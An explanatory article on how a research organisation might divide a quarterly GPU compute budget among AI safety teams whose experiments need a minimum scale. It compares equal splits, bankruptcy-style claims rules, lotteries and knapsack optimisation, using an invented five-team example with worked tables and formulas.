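# Dividing a shared compute budget among AI safety teams whose experiments need a minimum scale

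## One compute budget, several safety teams, and a minimum useful size

AI safety research studies why AI systems behave in harmful or unintended ways and how developers can prevent it. In much of this work, researchers either change something in a model's training and measure the effect on its behaviour, or run an existing model through thousands of test tasks. Both need specialised chips, and research organisations rarely have enough for everyone, so someone has to decide how much each team gets. This is harder than dividing most budgets because researchers learn little or nothing from many of these experiments below a certain size. A team that receives half of what its experiment needs may end up with no result.

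### Compute and the quarterly budget

Compute means processing capacity on AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units, or GPUs. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour. A team could use 1,000 GPU-hours by running ten chips for 100 hours or 100 chips for ten hours. In July 2026 Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs, priced 32 of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $64 an hour, or $2 per GPU-hour.

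The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and used about half for research and development and half to serve its products. Epoch AI also found that final training runs, which produce the models customers use, took only a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies at the frontier spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work.

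Having more chips has not ended the competition for them. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about compute allocation. The research institute Ai2 runs thousands of GPUs for about 150 researchers. According to its *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, outstanding requests at any moment total two to three times the number of GPUs available.

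Organisations commonly allocate compute for a fixed period at a time. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reassesses its compute allocations every quarter and that its researchers can ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. One source in the article said that a lack of compute had stymied a safety team's more ambitious ideas. Unlike unspent money, the hours a chip stands idle cannot be saved for later.

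### Why an experiment can have a minimum scale

The minimum scale of an experiment is the least compute that gives a usable result. It can come from random noise in the results, from a behaviour that only larger models show, or from a model too big to fit on a few chips. These causes are independent, and a team may face all three.

Noise is the most ordinary reason for a minimum size. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the training data, which are set by a number called the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek, training existing models further on a specialised dataset. They spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before they retrained one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been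 interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores.

The remedy is to repeat each version of the experiment and compare averages. The number of runs needed per version follows from a standard formula:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

Here σ is the spread between identical runs (a standard deviation of 4.4 points in the Greek study) and Δ is the true difference the researchers hope to detect. The two z terms, 1.96 and about 1.28, set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of catching a real effect at 90%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 runs per version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they didn't have enough compute for either. Both figures are rough because their estimate of σ rests on only three runs, but an effect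 half as large still takes four times as many runs, since the formula squares Δ. If a run takes 10,000 GPU-hours, comparing two versions takes 220,000 GPU-hours at 11 runs each and 800,000 at 40.

Tests of finished models are noisy too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. Across ten identical runs, each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, a researcher needs about 36 runs per agent to detect a one-point difference, about nine to detect a two-point difference, and only one to detect a ten-point difference.

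Safety measurements behave the same way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model could produce a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Yet every fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than the original, so one run would have been enough to get the direction right. The number of runs needed because of noise therefore depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. This minimum is also soft, since a team with too few runs still gets a weak answer, and the usefulness of that answer depends on the decision it informs.

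Repeating an experiment does not help if the model lacks the behaviour under study. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an ability as emergent when models do no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Some safety problems follow a similar pattern. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this effect in 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), training each with two seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds, and three others showed it with one. A team with only enough compute to fine-tune a model of 8 billion parameters on the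 same code would have had nothing to study.

That threshold is not fixed. One of the three inconsistent models had 671 billion parameters, but Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which medical training data produced the effect in a model with 32 billion. Researchers also dispute how sudden such jumps are. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports an objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that a measure counting only fully correct answers can make progress look sudden even when the probability the model assigns to the right answer rises smoothly.

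Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured that probability in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* and found that it still stayed near zero during training, then rose sharply. They compared small language models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some seeds at the smaller sizes never succeeded, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. This suggests that a behaviour is more likely to appear in a larger model, but not that it appears at a known size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

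A large model also has to fit in memory, which can require many chips at once. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning with Adam, a common training algorithm, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient (the direction in which training should adjust it) and twelve for the algorithm's own records. A model with 32.8 billion parameters therefore needs 525 gigabytes before it processes any text, and one B300 chip holds 275. The engineers spread the model over 16 chips.

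Just running a large model can take many GPUs. For Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* gives 16 GPUs as the smallest workable group on common hardware. NVIDIA lists 32 H200 chips as a prerequisite for one way of running its successor, Kimi K3. A safety team with eight such chips cannot run either model in these setups, even if it keeps the chips all year.

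Engineers can get around the memory limit. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes a system that trains models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU by keeping the parameters in the host computer's ordinary memory and streaming them through the chip. But a job of 100,000 GPU-hours would still take one chip more than 11 years, so any deadline sets a minimum number of chips. The company Arcee trained the two smaller models of its Trinity family on clusters of 512 chips and the large one on 2,048, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

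### Total hours and chips at once

An organisation can run short of GPU-hours over the quarter or of chips at a given moment. If it owns 460 chips, it has about one million GPU-hours over 90 days. A job that needs 2,048 chips for 20 days uses about the same number of GPU-hours, but the organisation cannot run it because it has too few chips.

The form of a team's share matters for the same reason. One fifth of this budget is 200,000 GPU-hours, which the organisation can give a team as 92 chips for the whole quarter or as hours to use on whichever chips are free. A job that needs 128 chips at once can never start on the 92 chips, but the hours are enough to run it for 65 days. Ai2 used to cap how many GPUs each team could hold at once with protection from interruption, and it now gives out budgets of GPU time instead. Scheduling software from NVIDIA can also divide chips according to each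 team's use over past days and weeks, so that a team that has waited can take a large block for a while.

### Return curves

A return curve plots an experiment's expected value against the compute it receives. Expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so it already accounts for the chance that the experiment fails.

Some curves flatten from the start, with each hour of compute bringing less than the one before. This might happen when a team searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and finds the easy ones first.

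Other experiments have S-shaped returns, which rise faster and faster at first and then flatten. A comparison of two noisy training methods can look like this. The first two or three runs show little, the next several produce a reliable result, and later runs only refine it. The efficient scale on such a curve is the amount of compute at which value per unit of compute is highest.

The extreme case is a sharp threshold, where the curve is zero below the minimum scale, jumps to its full value there, and stays flat beyond it. A model that needs 16 chips to run at all comes close to this case.

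Companies that test changes to their products face a similar allocation problem. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), a firm has a fixed pool of users, each of whom can take part in only one test at a time, and divides the pool among untested ideas to maximise total expected return. The best division depends on how a test's expected return grows with its number of users, which depends partly on how the firm uses its results. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) finds that the average return per user falls as a test grows, which favours many small tests. If the firm launches a change only on very strong evidence, that result is no longer guaranteed, and adding users to existing tests can be better than starting another. A safety team whose findings count only when they are beyond reasonable doubt is in a similar position.

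### Five teams and 100 units

In this invented example, an organisation has one million GPU-hours a quarter, equivalent to about 460 chips running for 90 days. The budget is divided into 100 units of 10,000 GPU-hours. Five safety teams each propose one experiment.

| Team | Minimum scale (units) | Expected value at or above the minimum | Chips needed if the run lasts all quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
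| A | 60 | 66 | about 280 |
| B | 50 | 54 | about 230 |
| C | 50 | 50 | about 230 |
| D | 30 | 24 | about 140 |
| E | 10 | 7 | about 46 |
| All five | 200 | 201 | about 930 |

Each experiment yields nothing below its minimum compute and gains nothing from compute above it. The minimums total 200 units, twice the budget, so the organisation cannot run all five experiments in one quarter. The values are points on a common scale, and only their proportions matter. The table limits total hours but doesn't specify how many chips each job needs at once.

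The value column is the hardest to fill in. A team that improves a product can compare its compute bill with sales, but a safety team produces knowledge that brings in no revenue, such as the finding that a training method makes models more deceptive or that a proposed safeguard fails. Team A's 66 therefore has to be somebody's estimate. Other basic research has the same problem, and Ai2's leaders handle it by funding each research effort in advance according to their judgement of its likely impact. Ai2 also points out that users often know the value of their own jobs better than the organisation does and may have reasons to hide it.

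There are four main proposals for dividing the 100 units. An equal split gives every team 20 units in the same quarter. A concentrated allocation funds some experiments at full size and gives the others nothing that quarter. Staged funding starts with small amounts for pilots, which are small runs meant to show whether the full-size experiment is worth funding, and adds more only for work that passes a test. A shared pool belongs to no team, and a scheduler assigns its chips to jobs over time, so each team waits its turn for as many chips as its job needs.

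## The case for equal shares

Several arguments for an equal split concern fairness and how an organisation makes decisions, and they would still hold if another way of dividing the compute produced somewhat more research.

### Fairness, judgement and cost

Economists who study how to divide a sum among competing claims usually begin by requiring that equal claims receive equal amounts. *Historical claims problems* (2025) calls this the basic impartiality requirement. If two safety teams have equally good claims, a manager who gives one of them more compute owes the other a reason, and often the only reason is a guess about whose research will turn out better.

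With an equal split, nobody has to estimate what each team's experiment is worth or defend the estimate. It also protects unpopular approaches. A team that suspects the organisation's favourite safety method doesn't work would otherwise have to ask the people who believe in that method for chips. Vaesen and Katzav (2017), in *How much would each researcher receive if competitive government research funding were distributed equally?*, make a similar argument about science as a whole. They argue that equal funding could reduce harms such as the reinforcement of established views, and that it spreads the risk when nobody knows which line of research will succeed.

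Competing for resources also takes time. *Australians are gambling too much time on grant applications* (Ni and Nanan, 2026) cites a 2013 estimate that Australian researchers spent about four centuries of working time a year on applications that failed. Equal shares would save far less time in an organisation with five teams, where somebody can read every proposal. A better argument there is that equal shares make planning easier. A team that knows its share before the quarter begins can choose experiments to fit it, and doesn't have to plan separately for winning and losing the compute.

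### When an equal split produces the most

Under some conditions an equal split is also the most productive division. Suppose all n teams have the same return curve f, so that x units are worth f(x) to any of them, and suppose the curve flattens from the start. On such a curve the average of the values at several points is never higher than the value at the average point, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. If the teams receive x₁ to xₙ units out of a budget B, then

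$$f(x_1)+\dots+f(x_n)\;\le\; n\,f\!\left(\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{n}\right)=n\,f\!\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)$$

If all teams get the same diminishing returns from compute, no division of the budget produces more total value than an equal split. An extra unit adds less for a team with more compute than for a team with less, so moving units from the first to the second raises the total until the two are level. For example, if x units are worth 10√x, five teams with 20 units each produce about 224, two teams with 50 each produce about 141, and one team with all 100 produces 100.

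If the curves flatten but differ from team to team, the best division makes the last unit of compute equally valuable for every team, which usually means unequal shares. But the organisation may not know which team has the better curve. If it has no reason to rank them, every team has the same expected curve, which also flattens because it is an average of flattening curves. The proof then applies to the expected curve, so equal shares are the best choice.

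The proof fails when experiments have a minimum scale, because returns no longer diminish from the first unit. In the five-team example, an equal share of 20 units is enough only for team E, whose experiment needs 10 units and is worth 7. The 80 units that go to the other teams produce nothing, and E has no use for its remaining 10.

### Equal shares of a national research budget

Critics of equal research funding have long worried about this kind of dilution, and Vaesen and Katzav tried to measure it. For each of three countries, they divided the annual government money that universities win through competition by the number of faculty members, then multiplied by five because projects commonly last five years. In the Netherlands, €756.9 million a year shared among 9,702 full-time posts comes to about €390,000 each over five years. They also calculated how much would remain for travel and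 equipment if researchers kept employing as many PhD students and postdocs as they do now.

| Country | Five-year share per researcher | Part left for travel and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $507,000 | $160,000 |
| United States | $599,000 | $418,000 |
| United Kingdom | $364,000 | $143,000 to $227,000 |

Vaesen and Katzav conclude that the fear of dilution is unjustified for the Netherlands and the United States, but concede that it may be justified for the United Kingdom, where some of the money would probably go to faculty salaries. They also suggest ways to make the shares larger. Five American researchers who pooled their grants would have about $2.1 million for travel and equipment, or $4.1 million if only 60% of researchers received grants. In the Netherlands, researchers in expensive fields could receive $715,000 and those in cheap fields $290,000.

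Vaesen told Times Higher Education that "it's not about fairness, it's about scientific progress". In his view, competition makes sense only if the winners perform extraordinarily above average, because their work has to make up for the time everyone else wastes on failed applications.

The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Should Research Funding Be Distributed Equally Among Scientists?*, finds the calculation a little circular. If the total budget and the number of researchers stay the same, the average grant does too, so it is no surprise that the average researcher could still afford the average number of students. Neuroskeptic also expects researchers to compete over who qualifies instead. That competition could be harsher, because the losers would no longer have small grants to fall back on. Safety teams could face the same problem if any group recognised as a team has a right to 20 units.

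Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* raises a different objection, that spreading money may help average output at the expense of the best results. It cites a Canadian study that favours spreading, in which the most cited article from a highly funded researcher had 14% fewer citations than the most cited article from two researchers with half the money each. But when Nintil drew samples from data on American medical researchers, a group funded at twice the median produced 22% more papers in the top 1% by citations than a group of twice as many researchers funded at around the median. Some of that gap may arise because better researchers attract more money, or because some fields cost more. Still, the gap matters to an organisation that expects a few ideas to be worth far more than all the others.

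Vaesen and Katzav excluded money for large infrastructure, such as high-end computing facilities, from their calculation, and this is its most important limit for AI compute. They show that equal shares could pay for people and ordinary equipment, but they did not test the idea on the kind of resource that safety teams are dividing. Even with infrastructure costs excluded, the shares are not far above some estimates of a minimum. The American share is about $120,000 a year. *Mean field game model of the impact of reductions in support* uses $100,000 a year in outside support as the level below which an engineering professor lacks the money for a viable research programme.

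The Dutch government later tried something close to equal shares. It offered new assistant professors with permanent contracts starter grants of €300,000 for research of their choice. Too many qualified, and the minister allowed universities to cut the grants to €150,000, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Universities given the green light to halve starter grants*. A later government cancelled the funding. In response, the University of Twente stopped even existing grant holders from spending any more, because it could not cover a shortfall of €13.3 million, according to its *starter and incentive grants on hold*.

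A team can predict its equal share of compute only as well as it can predict the total budget and the number of teams. If the organisation in the example grew to 11 teams, each would receive about nine units, and even E could not run its experiment.

### Rules for dividing a sum among larger claims

The five teams could object that equal amounts are the wrong kind of equality, since A needs six times as much as E. The same problem arises when a bankrupt company owes its creditors more than it has, and economists have worked out several rules for it. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) reports that the most common rule in practice is proportional division, which pays every claimant the same fraction of its claim. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claimed. Constrained equal losses makes the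 shortfalls as equal as possible without giving anyone less than zero.

If each team claims its minimum scale, the claims add up to 200 units and the rules divide the 100 available units as follows.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Constrained equal awards | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Proportional | 30 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
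| Constrained equal losses | 37.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

Constrained equal awards redistributes the ten units that E can't use among the other four teams, but their shares are all still too small to run their experiments. Proportional division is worse than an equal split because it takes compute from the one team that had enough. A fourth rule, the Talmud rule, combines equal awards and equal losses. When the budget is exactly half the total claims, as it is here, it gives each team half its claim, which is the same as the proportional result.

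These rules work for debts because a creditor who is owed $60 and gets $30 can spend the $30, but half the compute a minimum-scale experiment needs is no use to the team. Many standard rules are also continuous, meaning that a small change in the budget never causes a large change in what anyone receives. No sensible rule for experiments with sharp thresholds can have that property. With 100 units the organisation can run both B and C, but with 99 it can run only one, so one team drops from 50 units to none.

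Equal treatment also has a drawback, since it can leave every team with too little compute. Suppose only B and C were asking, each needed 50 units, and the organisation had only 50. Their claims are identical, so the impartiality requirement gives each of them 25, and neither can run its experiment. Any rule that lets one experiment run has to favour one team over another with the same claim.

### Equal chances in place of equal amounts

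A coin toss solves the problem of teams B and C by giving each the same chance of receiving all 50 units, so one experiment always runs.

The same method works for all five teams, because their experiments can be split into two groups that each use the whole budget. B and C need 50 units each, and A, D and E need 60, 30 and 10. Flipping a fair coin to choose which group runs gives every team a one-in-two chance of running at full size. No lottery could give all five a higher equal chance, because their experiments together need twice the budget. The result is worth 104 if B and C win and 97 if A, D and E win, for an expected value of 100.5.

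On average, the coin flip gives each team the same compute as proportional division: 30 units for A, 25 each for B and C, 15 for D and 5 for E. Proportional division guarantees those amounts but produces nothing. The coin flip funds each experiment fully or not at all, and its expected value is 100.5, half of the total possible value of 201. It also doesn't use the value estimates. Always funding B and C would be worth 104, so avoiding a ranking of the teams lowers the expected value by 3.5 points.

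An organisation might instead draw the five names in random order and fund each team whose experiment fits in the remaining budget. This seems just as fair, but it favours small experiments, which can fit into a smaller remainder. D and E would each run 87% of the time, B and C 40% and A only 33%. The expected value would be about 90.5, partly because the draw often ends with ten units unspent. A, B and C would each receive an average of 20 units, the same as under an equal split. A supporter of equality therefore has to decide whether teams should have equal chances or equal average compute.

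The coin flip also depends on the experiment sizes happening to fit together. If C needed 55 units instead of 50, no two of A, B and C could run in the same quarter, and the best equal chance for all five teams would fall from one half to one third. D and E could still run every time alongside whichever of A, B and C won, so holding them to one third for the sake of equality would leave compute idle.

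Even if every team has an equal chance in the draw, the losing teams get no compute for the quarter. They still have the same salaries to justify and the same deadlines, and nobody can tell them that their proposals were worse. They also lose the predictability that made an equal split attractive. If every team brings a new experiment of the same size each quarter, there is a one-in-eight chance that one of the two groups will lose four coin flips in a row and get nothing for a year. Taking turns would remove that risk, and teams could also trade guaranteed shares among themselves.

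With a lottery, the organisation still doesn't have to judge merit, and an unpopular team has the same chance as a popular one. But somebody has to check each experiment's minimum scale, because the minimums now determine which experiments can run together.

### What research funders have learned from lotteries

Several research funders already use lotteries, mostly because they doubt that reviewers can rank good proposals. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that review panels cannot accurately identify the best applications, and that reviewers' biases matter more when money is scarce. They propose a modified lottery, in which reviewers select the strong proposals and a random draw chooses among them.

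The Health Research Council of New Zealand started using a lottery in 2013 to award its NZ$150,000 Explorer Grants. According to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*, the council treats all eligible proposals as equally deserving. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants and found that most agreed with the use of a lottery.

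Other funders use chance more sparingly. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, panels drew lots only when they could not otherwise separate applications close to the funding threshold. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that panels drew lots in 8 of 134 cases, and that some panel members had reservations at first but acceptance grew over time.

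In 2024, a German foundation for innovation in higher education used a lottery to decide who could submit full proposals. It drew 500 of 6,033 short expressions of interest, and reviewers later chose 152 proposals to fund. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone interested had been free to submit a full proposal. The second figure depends on applicants' own guesses about whether they would have applied.

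Applicants were almost evenly divided, with 49.6% preferring the lottery and 47.8% a conventional competition. Only 35% thought the lottery was fairer, although *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* reports that fairness is the funders' strongest reason for using chance. An organisation that adopts a lottery to be fair to its safety teams may find that they would rather have their proposals judged.

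Many large funders remain reluctant to adopt partial lotteries. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council among those that have explored them but not adopted them, and warns that giving peer review less weight could damage public trust. In *Funding by Lottery*, Barnett (2016) attributes the slow uptake to agency staff and politicians finding the idea unpalatable.

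Most of these lotteries award small grants, though the amounts have grown. In The Scientist's *Q&A*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation describes a three-year trial of partial lotteries for grants of $500,000 and $800,000, which make up about a tenth of its research project funding. The innovation charity Nesta supports random funding but questions whether it suits large infrastructure projects, where there are few participants and a decision by lot might not be politically acceptable. Five teams competing for blocks of up to 60% of a compute budget are much closer to that case than to a small-grants scheme. A funder that makes 152 awards can expect good and bad luck to even out across them, which is less likely for the organisation in the example because it tosses only one coin a quarter.

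## The case for funding a few experiments at full size

In the five-team example, an equal split of the 100 units is worth 7 points, and a coin toss between two groups of teams is worth 100.5 on average. A manager who trusts the value estimates can reach 104 by picking the most valuable set of experiments that fits in the budget. Choosing that set is a 0–1 knapsack problem, named after a hiker who can't carry everything and must take each item whole or leave it behind.

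### Choosing which experiments to run

Let sᵢ be the minimum scale of team i's experiment, vᵢ its value and B the budget. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the experiment runs and 0 if it doesn't. The manager's problem is then

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i s_i x_i \le B,\qquad x_i\in\{0,1\}$$

The allocation with the highest total value can leave out the team with the best value per unit of compute. Team A ranks first on that ratio at 1.10 points per unit, followed by B at 1.08, C at 1.00, D at 0.80 and E at 0.70. If the budget is allocated in that order, A's experiment takes 60 units. The remaining 40 are too few for B or C, so they go to D and E, and the total is 97 points. Funding B and C instead gives 104.

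The ranking fails because it doesn't account for how the rest of the budget is used. A earns 1.10 points per unit on 60 units, but only D and E can use the other 40, and they earn less than 0.78 per unit. B and C each earn slightly less per unit than A, but together they use the whole budget at 1.04 points per unit. If the organisation had 110 units, A and B would both fit, and the ranking would correctly choose them, for a total of 120 points.

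Ranking can do much worse than this. Suppose one experiment needs a single unit and is worth 2 points, while another needs all 100 units and is worth 100. The small one offers more value per unit, but funding it first leaves too little compute for the large one. *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization* (Srivastava and Bullo, 2011) describes a standard fix. The manager goes down the list until an experiment doesn't fit, then compares everything chosen so far with that one experiment alone and keeps whichever is worth more. This always achieves at least half of the best possible value.

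A method called dynamic programming finds the best set exactly. It starts with one team, adds the others one at a time, and records the best result for every possible budget along the way. Let V(i, w) be the highest value that the first i teams can produce with w units. Either team i stays out, and the best value is the same as without it, or team i runs, adding vᵢ and leaving w − sᵢ units for the teams before it:

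$$V(i,w)=\max\{\,V(i-1,w),\;\; v_i+V(i-1,\,w-s_i)\,\}$$

The second option is available only if sᵢ is no larger than w. All five experiments need a multiple of ten units, so it is enough to consider budgets in steps of ten. These are the results for most of them:

| Teams considered | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
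| A, B | 0 | 0 | 54 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 54 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 104 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 24 | 54 | 66 | 66 | 78 | 90 | 104 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 7 | 24 | 54 | 66 | 73 | 78 | 90 | 104 |

Adding B does not change the total at 100 units, because A and B together need 110. When C joins, the manager compares the existing 66 points with C's 50 points plus the most points the remaining 50 units can earn. The row above shows that this is 54, so the new total is 104.

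To identify the teams in the best set, the manager reads the last column from the bottom up. The value doesn't change when E or D joins, so neither runs. It rises from 66 to 104 when C joins, so C runs and leaves 50 units. In the column for 50 units, the value rises from 0 to 54 when B joins, so B runs too and nothing is left for A.

With five teams, a manager could check all 32 combinations. Thirty proposals have more than a billion combinations, but for a budget of 100 units the dynamic programming table would have only 3,000 entries. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, but in practice the difficult cases involve numbers far more precise than anyone's estimate of the GPU-hours an experiment needs.

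The bottom row also shows that a small budget cut can change the best set entirely. With 90 units instead of 100, the best set is A and D.

The formula also assumes that the values add up, but they may not if two teams study related questions. Suppose B and C test similar safeguards, and C's result is worth only 40 points once B's is known. The pair is then worth 94, and A, D and E become the better choice. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* considers an extreme case, in which a firm can launch only one of the ideas it tests. The best plan then includes far fewer tests than it would if the firm could launch every idea that works.

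### How many experiments to run when they look alike

The knapsack formulation assumes that every experiment has a sharp threshold. Many return curves are smoother, so the manager has to decide both which experiments run and how much compute each one gets. A theorem in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* covers the case where all experiments share the same S-shaped return curve f. The theorem depends on the efficient scale x*, the amount of compute at which value per unit of compute, f(x)/x, is highest.

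If the whole budget is smaller than x*, the manager should give it all to one experiment. If the budget is larger than x* but too small to give every team x*, the manager should fund as many experiments as possible at x* each and give the others nothing. If an equal split would give every team more than x*, the manager should split the budget equally.

For example, suppose an experiment that gets x units of compute has value f(x) = x²/(x² + 100), which rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows. Value per unit of compute is highest at x* = 10, where an experiment is worth 0.5. The best divisions among five identical teams are as follows.

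| Budget (units) | Best division | Total value | Value of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One team gets 8 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 30 | Three teams get 10 each | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| 100 | Five teams get 20 each | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Below the efficient scale, the value per unit of compute rises with an experiment's size, so each unit is worth most in the largest experiment the budget allows. With a budget of 8 units, that means funding a single experiment of 8 units.

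Output per unit of compute is highest at the efficient scale, where it is 0.05 in this example. Thirty units therefore can't produce more than 1.50, and three teams with 10 units each produce exactly that.

For the largest budget, we can replace the first part of the curve with a straight line from zero to the point at x*. The new curve never gets steeper, so by Jensen's inequality an equal split is best on it. The new curve is also never below the original, and the two are the same at 20 units per team, so an equal split is best on the original too.

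The benefit of concentrating compute depends on how scarce it is. With 8 units, concentrating compute triples the total value. With 30 units, it adds only 13%, although an equal split would give each team 6 units, well below the efficient scale. With 100 units, funding only two teams would cut the total value from 4.00 to 1.92.

A budget is rarely an exact multiple of the efficient scale. With 25 units, the manager could give two teams 10 each and a third team the remaining 5, for a total of 1.20. When the curves are identical, Srivastava and Bullo instead divide the entire budget, B, equally among m experiments, where m is the whole number that maximises m × f(B/m). Two teams with 12.5 units each produce a total of 1.22, and three with about 8.3 each produce 1.23, so running three experiments a little below the efficient scale is slightly better here. For the same reason, an equal split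 among all five teams becomes the best choice at about 45 units, before the budget reaches 50.

The theorem does not support concentration where the efficient scale is small. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* applies it to a Netflix testing programme with a pool of 250 million users, in which a typical test uses several million. If tests cost nothing to run, the best plan is to run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix was running, each much smaller. The paper also divides 250 million users among three Netflix programmes with different return curves, and the best shares are 112, 89 and 49 million. Every programme gets a share because the curves have already begun to flatten at those sizes.

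### Fifty years of S-shaped curves

Marketing researchers met this problem early, because a little advertising can go unnoticed and a lot can saturate the market. Freeland and Weinberg (1980), in *S-Shaped Response Functions*, found that the part of the curve below the inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, often has little influence on the best decision. They advised analysts to focus on locating that point and measuring the curve above it. A safety team therefore needs a good estimate of what an experiment would reveal near full size, but it doesn't need to know exactly how little a quarter-size experiment would reveal if the best plan would never fund one.

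Freeland and Weinberg also used the straight-line trick from the proof above, replacing the early part of each S-shaped curve with a straight line. This turns a hard problem into an easy one with diminishing returns, but the result can be misleading because the line assigns some value to experiments that are too small to work. In the five-team example, this method would give 60 units to A and 40 to B for an apparent total of 109.2, but B produces nothing with 40 units, so the real total is 66. Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis (2022), in *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives*, note that there is no limit to how badly this approximation can perform.

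Later researchers found ways to correct it. Ağralı and Geunes (2009) showed that the general problem is NP-hard and solved it exactly using branch and bound. This method splits the problem into cases, calculates an upper limit on the result each could give, and discards any case whose limit is below the result of a solution already found.

The five-team example takes only a few steps. Without A, the best choice is B and C, worth 104. With A, the straight-line limit is 109.2, so a choice that includes A could still be better. A and B don't fit in the budget together, and ruling out B lowers the limit to 106, which is still above 104. A and C don't fit together either, and ruling out C as well leaves A, D and E, worth 97. B and C are therefore the best choice.

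*Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) presents a general method for S-shaped return curves and tests it on problems such as bidding for many goods at once and sharing network capacity. A video call has much the same return curve as a minimum-scale experiment, since it is almost useless until it has enough bandwidth and gains little from more. In a bidding problem with 36 goods, the best solution gave nearly every good either the minimum bid or enough money to reach the part of its curve where returns flatten.

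They also showed that with one shared budget, the error from the straight-line approximation is no larger than the biggest gap between any one project's real curve and its straightened version. An organisation with hundreds of similar projects could ignore that error, but with five teams it could be almost as large as A's entire 66 points, so the manager should solve the problem exactly.

Srivastava and Bullo studied a security worker who divides a shift among many camera feeds. The chance of judging a feed correctly is an S-shaped function of the time spent watching it, so the best plan ignores some feeds and gives each of the others more than a critical amount of time. They also found that if each unit of time carries a penalty, the best amount to use falls gradually as the penalty rises, then drops straight to zero. For the curve in the previous example, the drop happens at a penalty of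 0.05 points per unit. A team should use more than 10 units if its penalty is below that level and none if it is above.

### When nobody knows exactly how much an experiment needs

These methods assume that the manager knows each experiment's minimum scale. In practice, a training run may crash and need repeating, or the results may be noisier than the team expected. The stochastic knapsack problem allows for this uncertainty. Each job has a range of possible sizes, and the manager learns its true size only when it runs. A job that doesn't finish within the budget is worth nothing.

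Suppose B's experiment is equally likely to need 50 or 60 units, and the manager plans to run B and then C. If B needs 50, both experiments finish and the total is 104 points. If B needs 60, C runs out of compute and the total is 54. The plan therefore averages 79 points. A manager who can change the plan after seeing how much B used would run D and E instead of C when only 40 units remain. That raises the average to 94.5, still less than the 97 points from A, D and E.

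Uncertainty can therefore reverse the original choice. B and C have a 7-point advantage only if both stay within their estimates, because together they need the whole budget and a small overrun by one prevents the other from finishing. If A overran by ten units instead, D could still run and the organisation would lose only E's 7 points.

*Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2008 result by Dean, Goemans and Vondrák about the value of being able to change the plan. When running a job uses nothing beyond its share of the budget, a well-chosen fixed order always gets at least a constant fraction of what the best plan that can change along the way would get, however many jobs there are.

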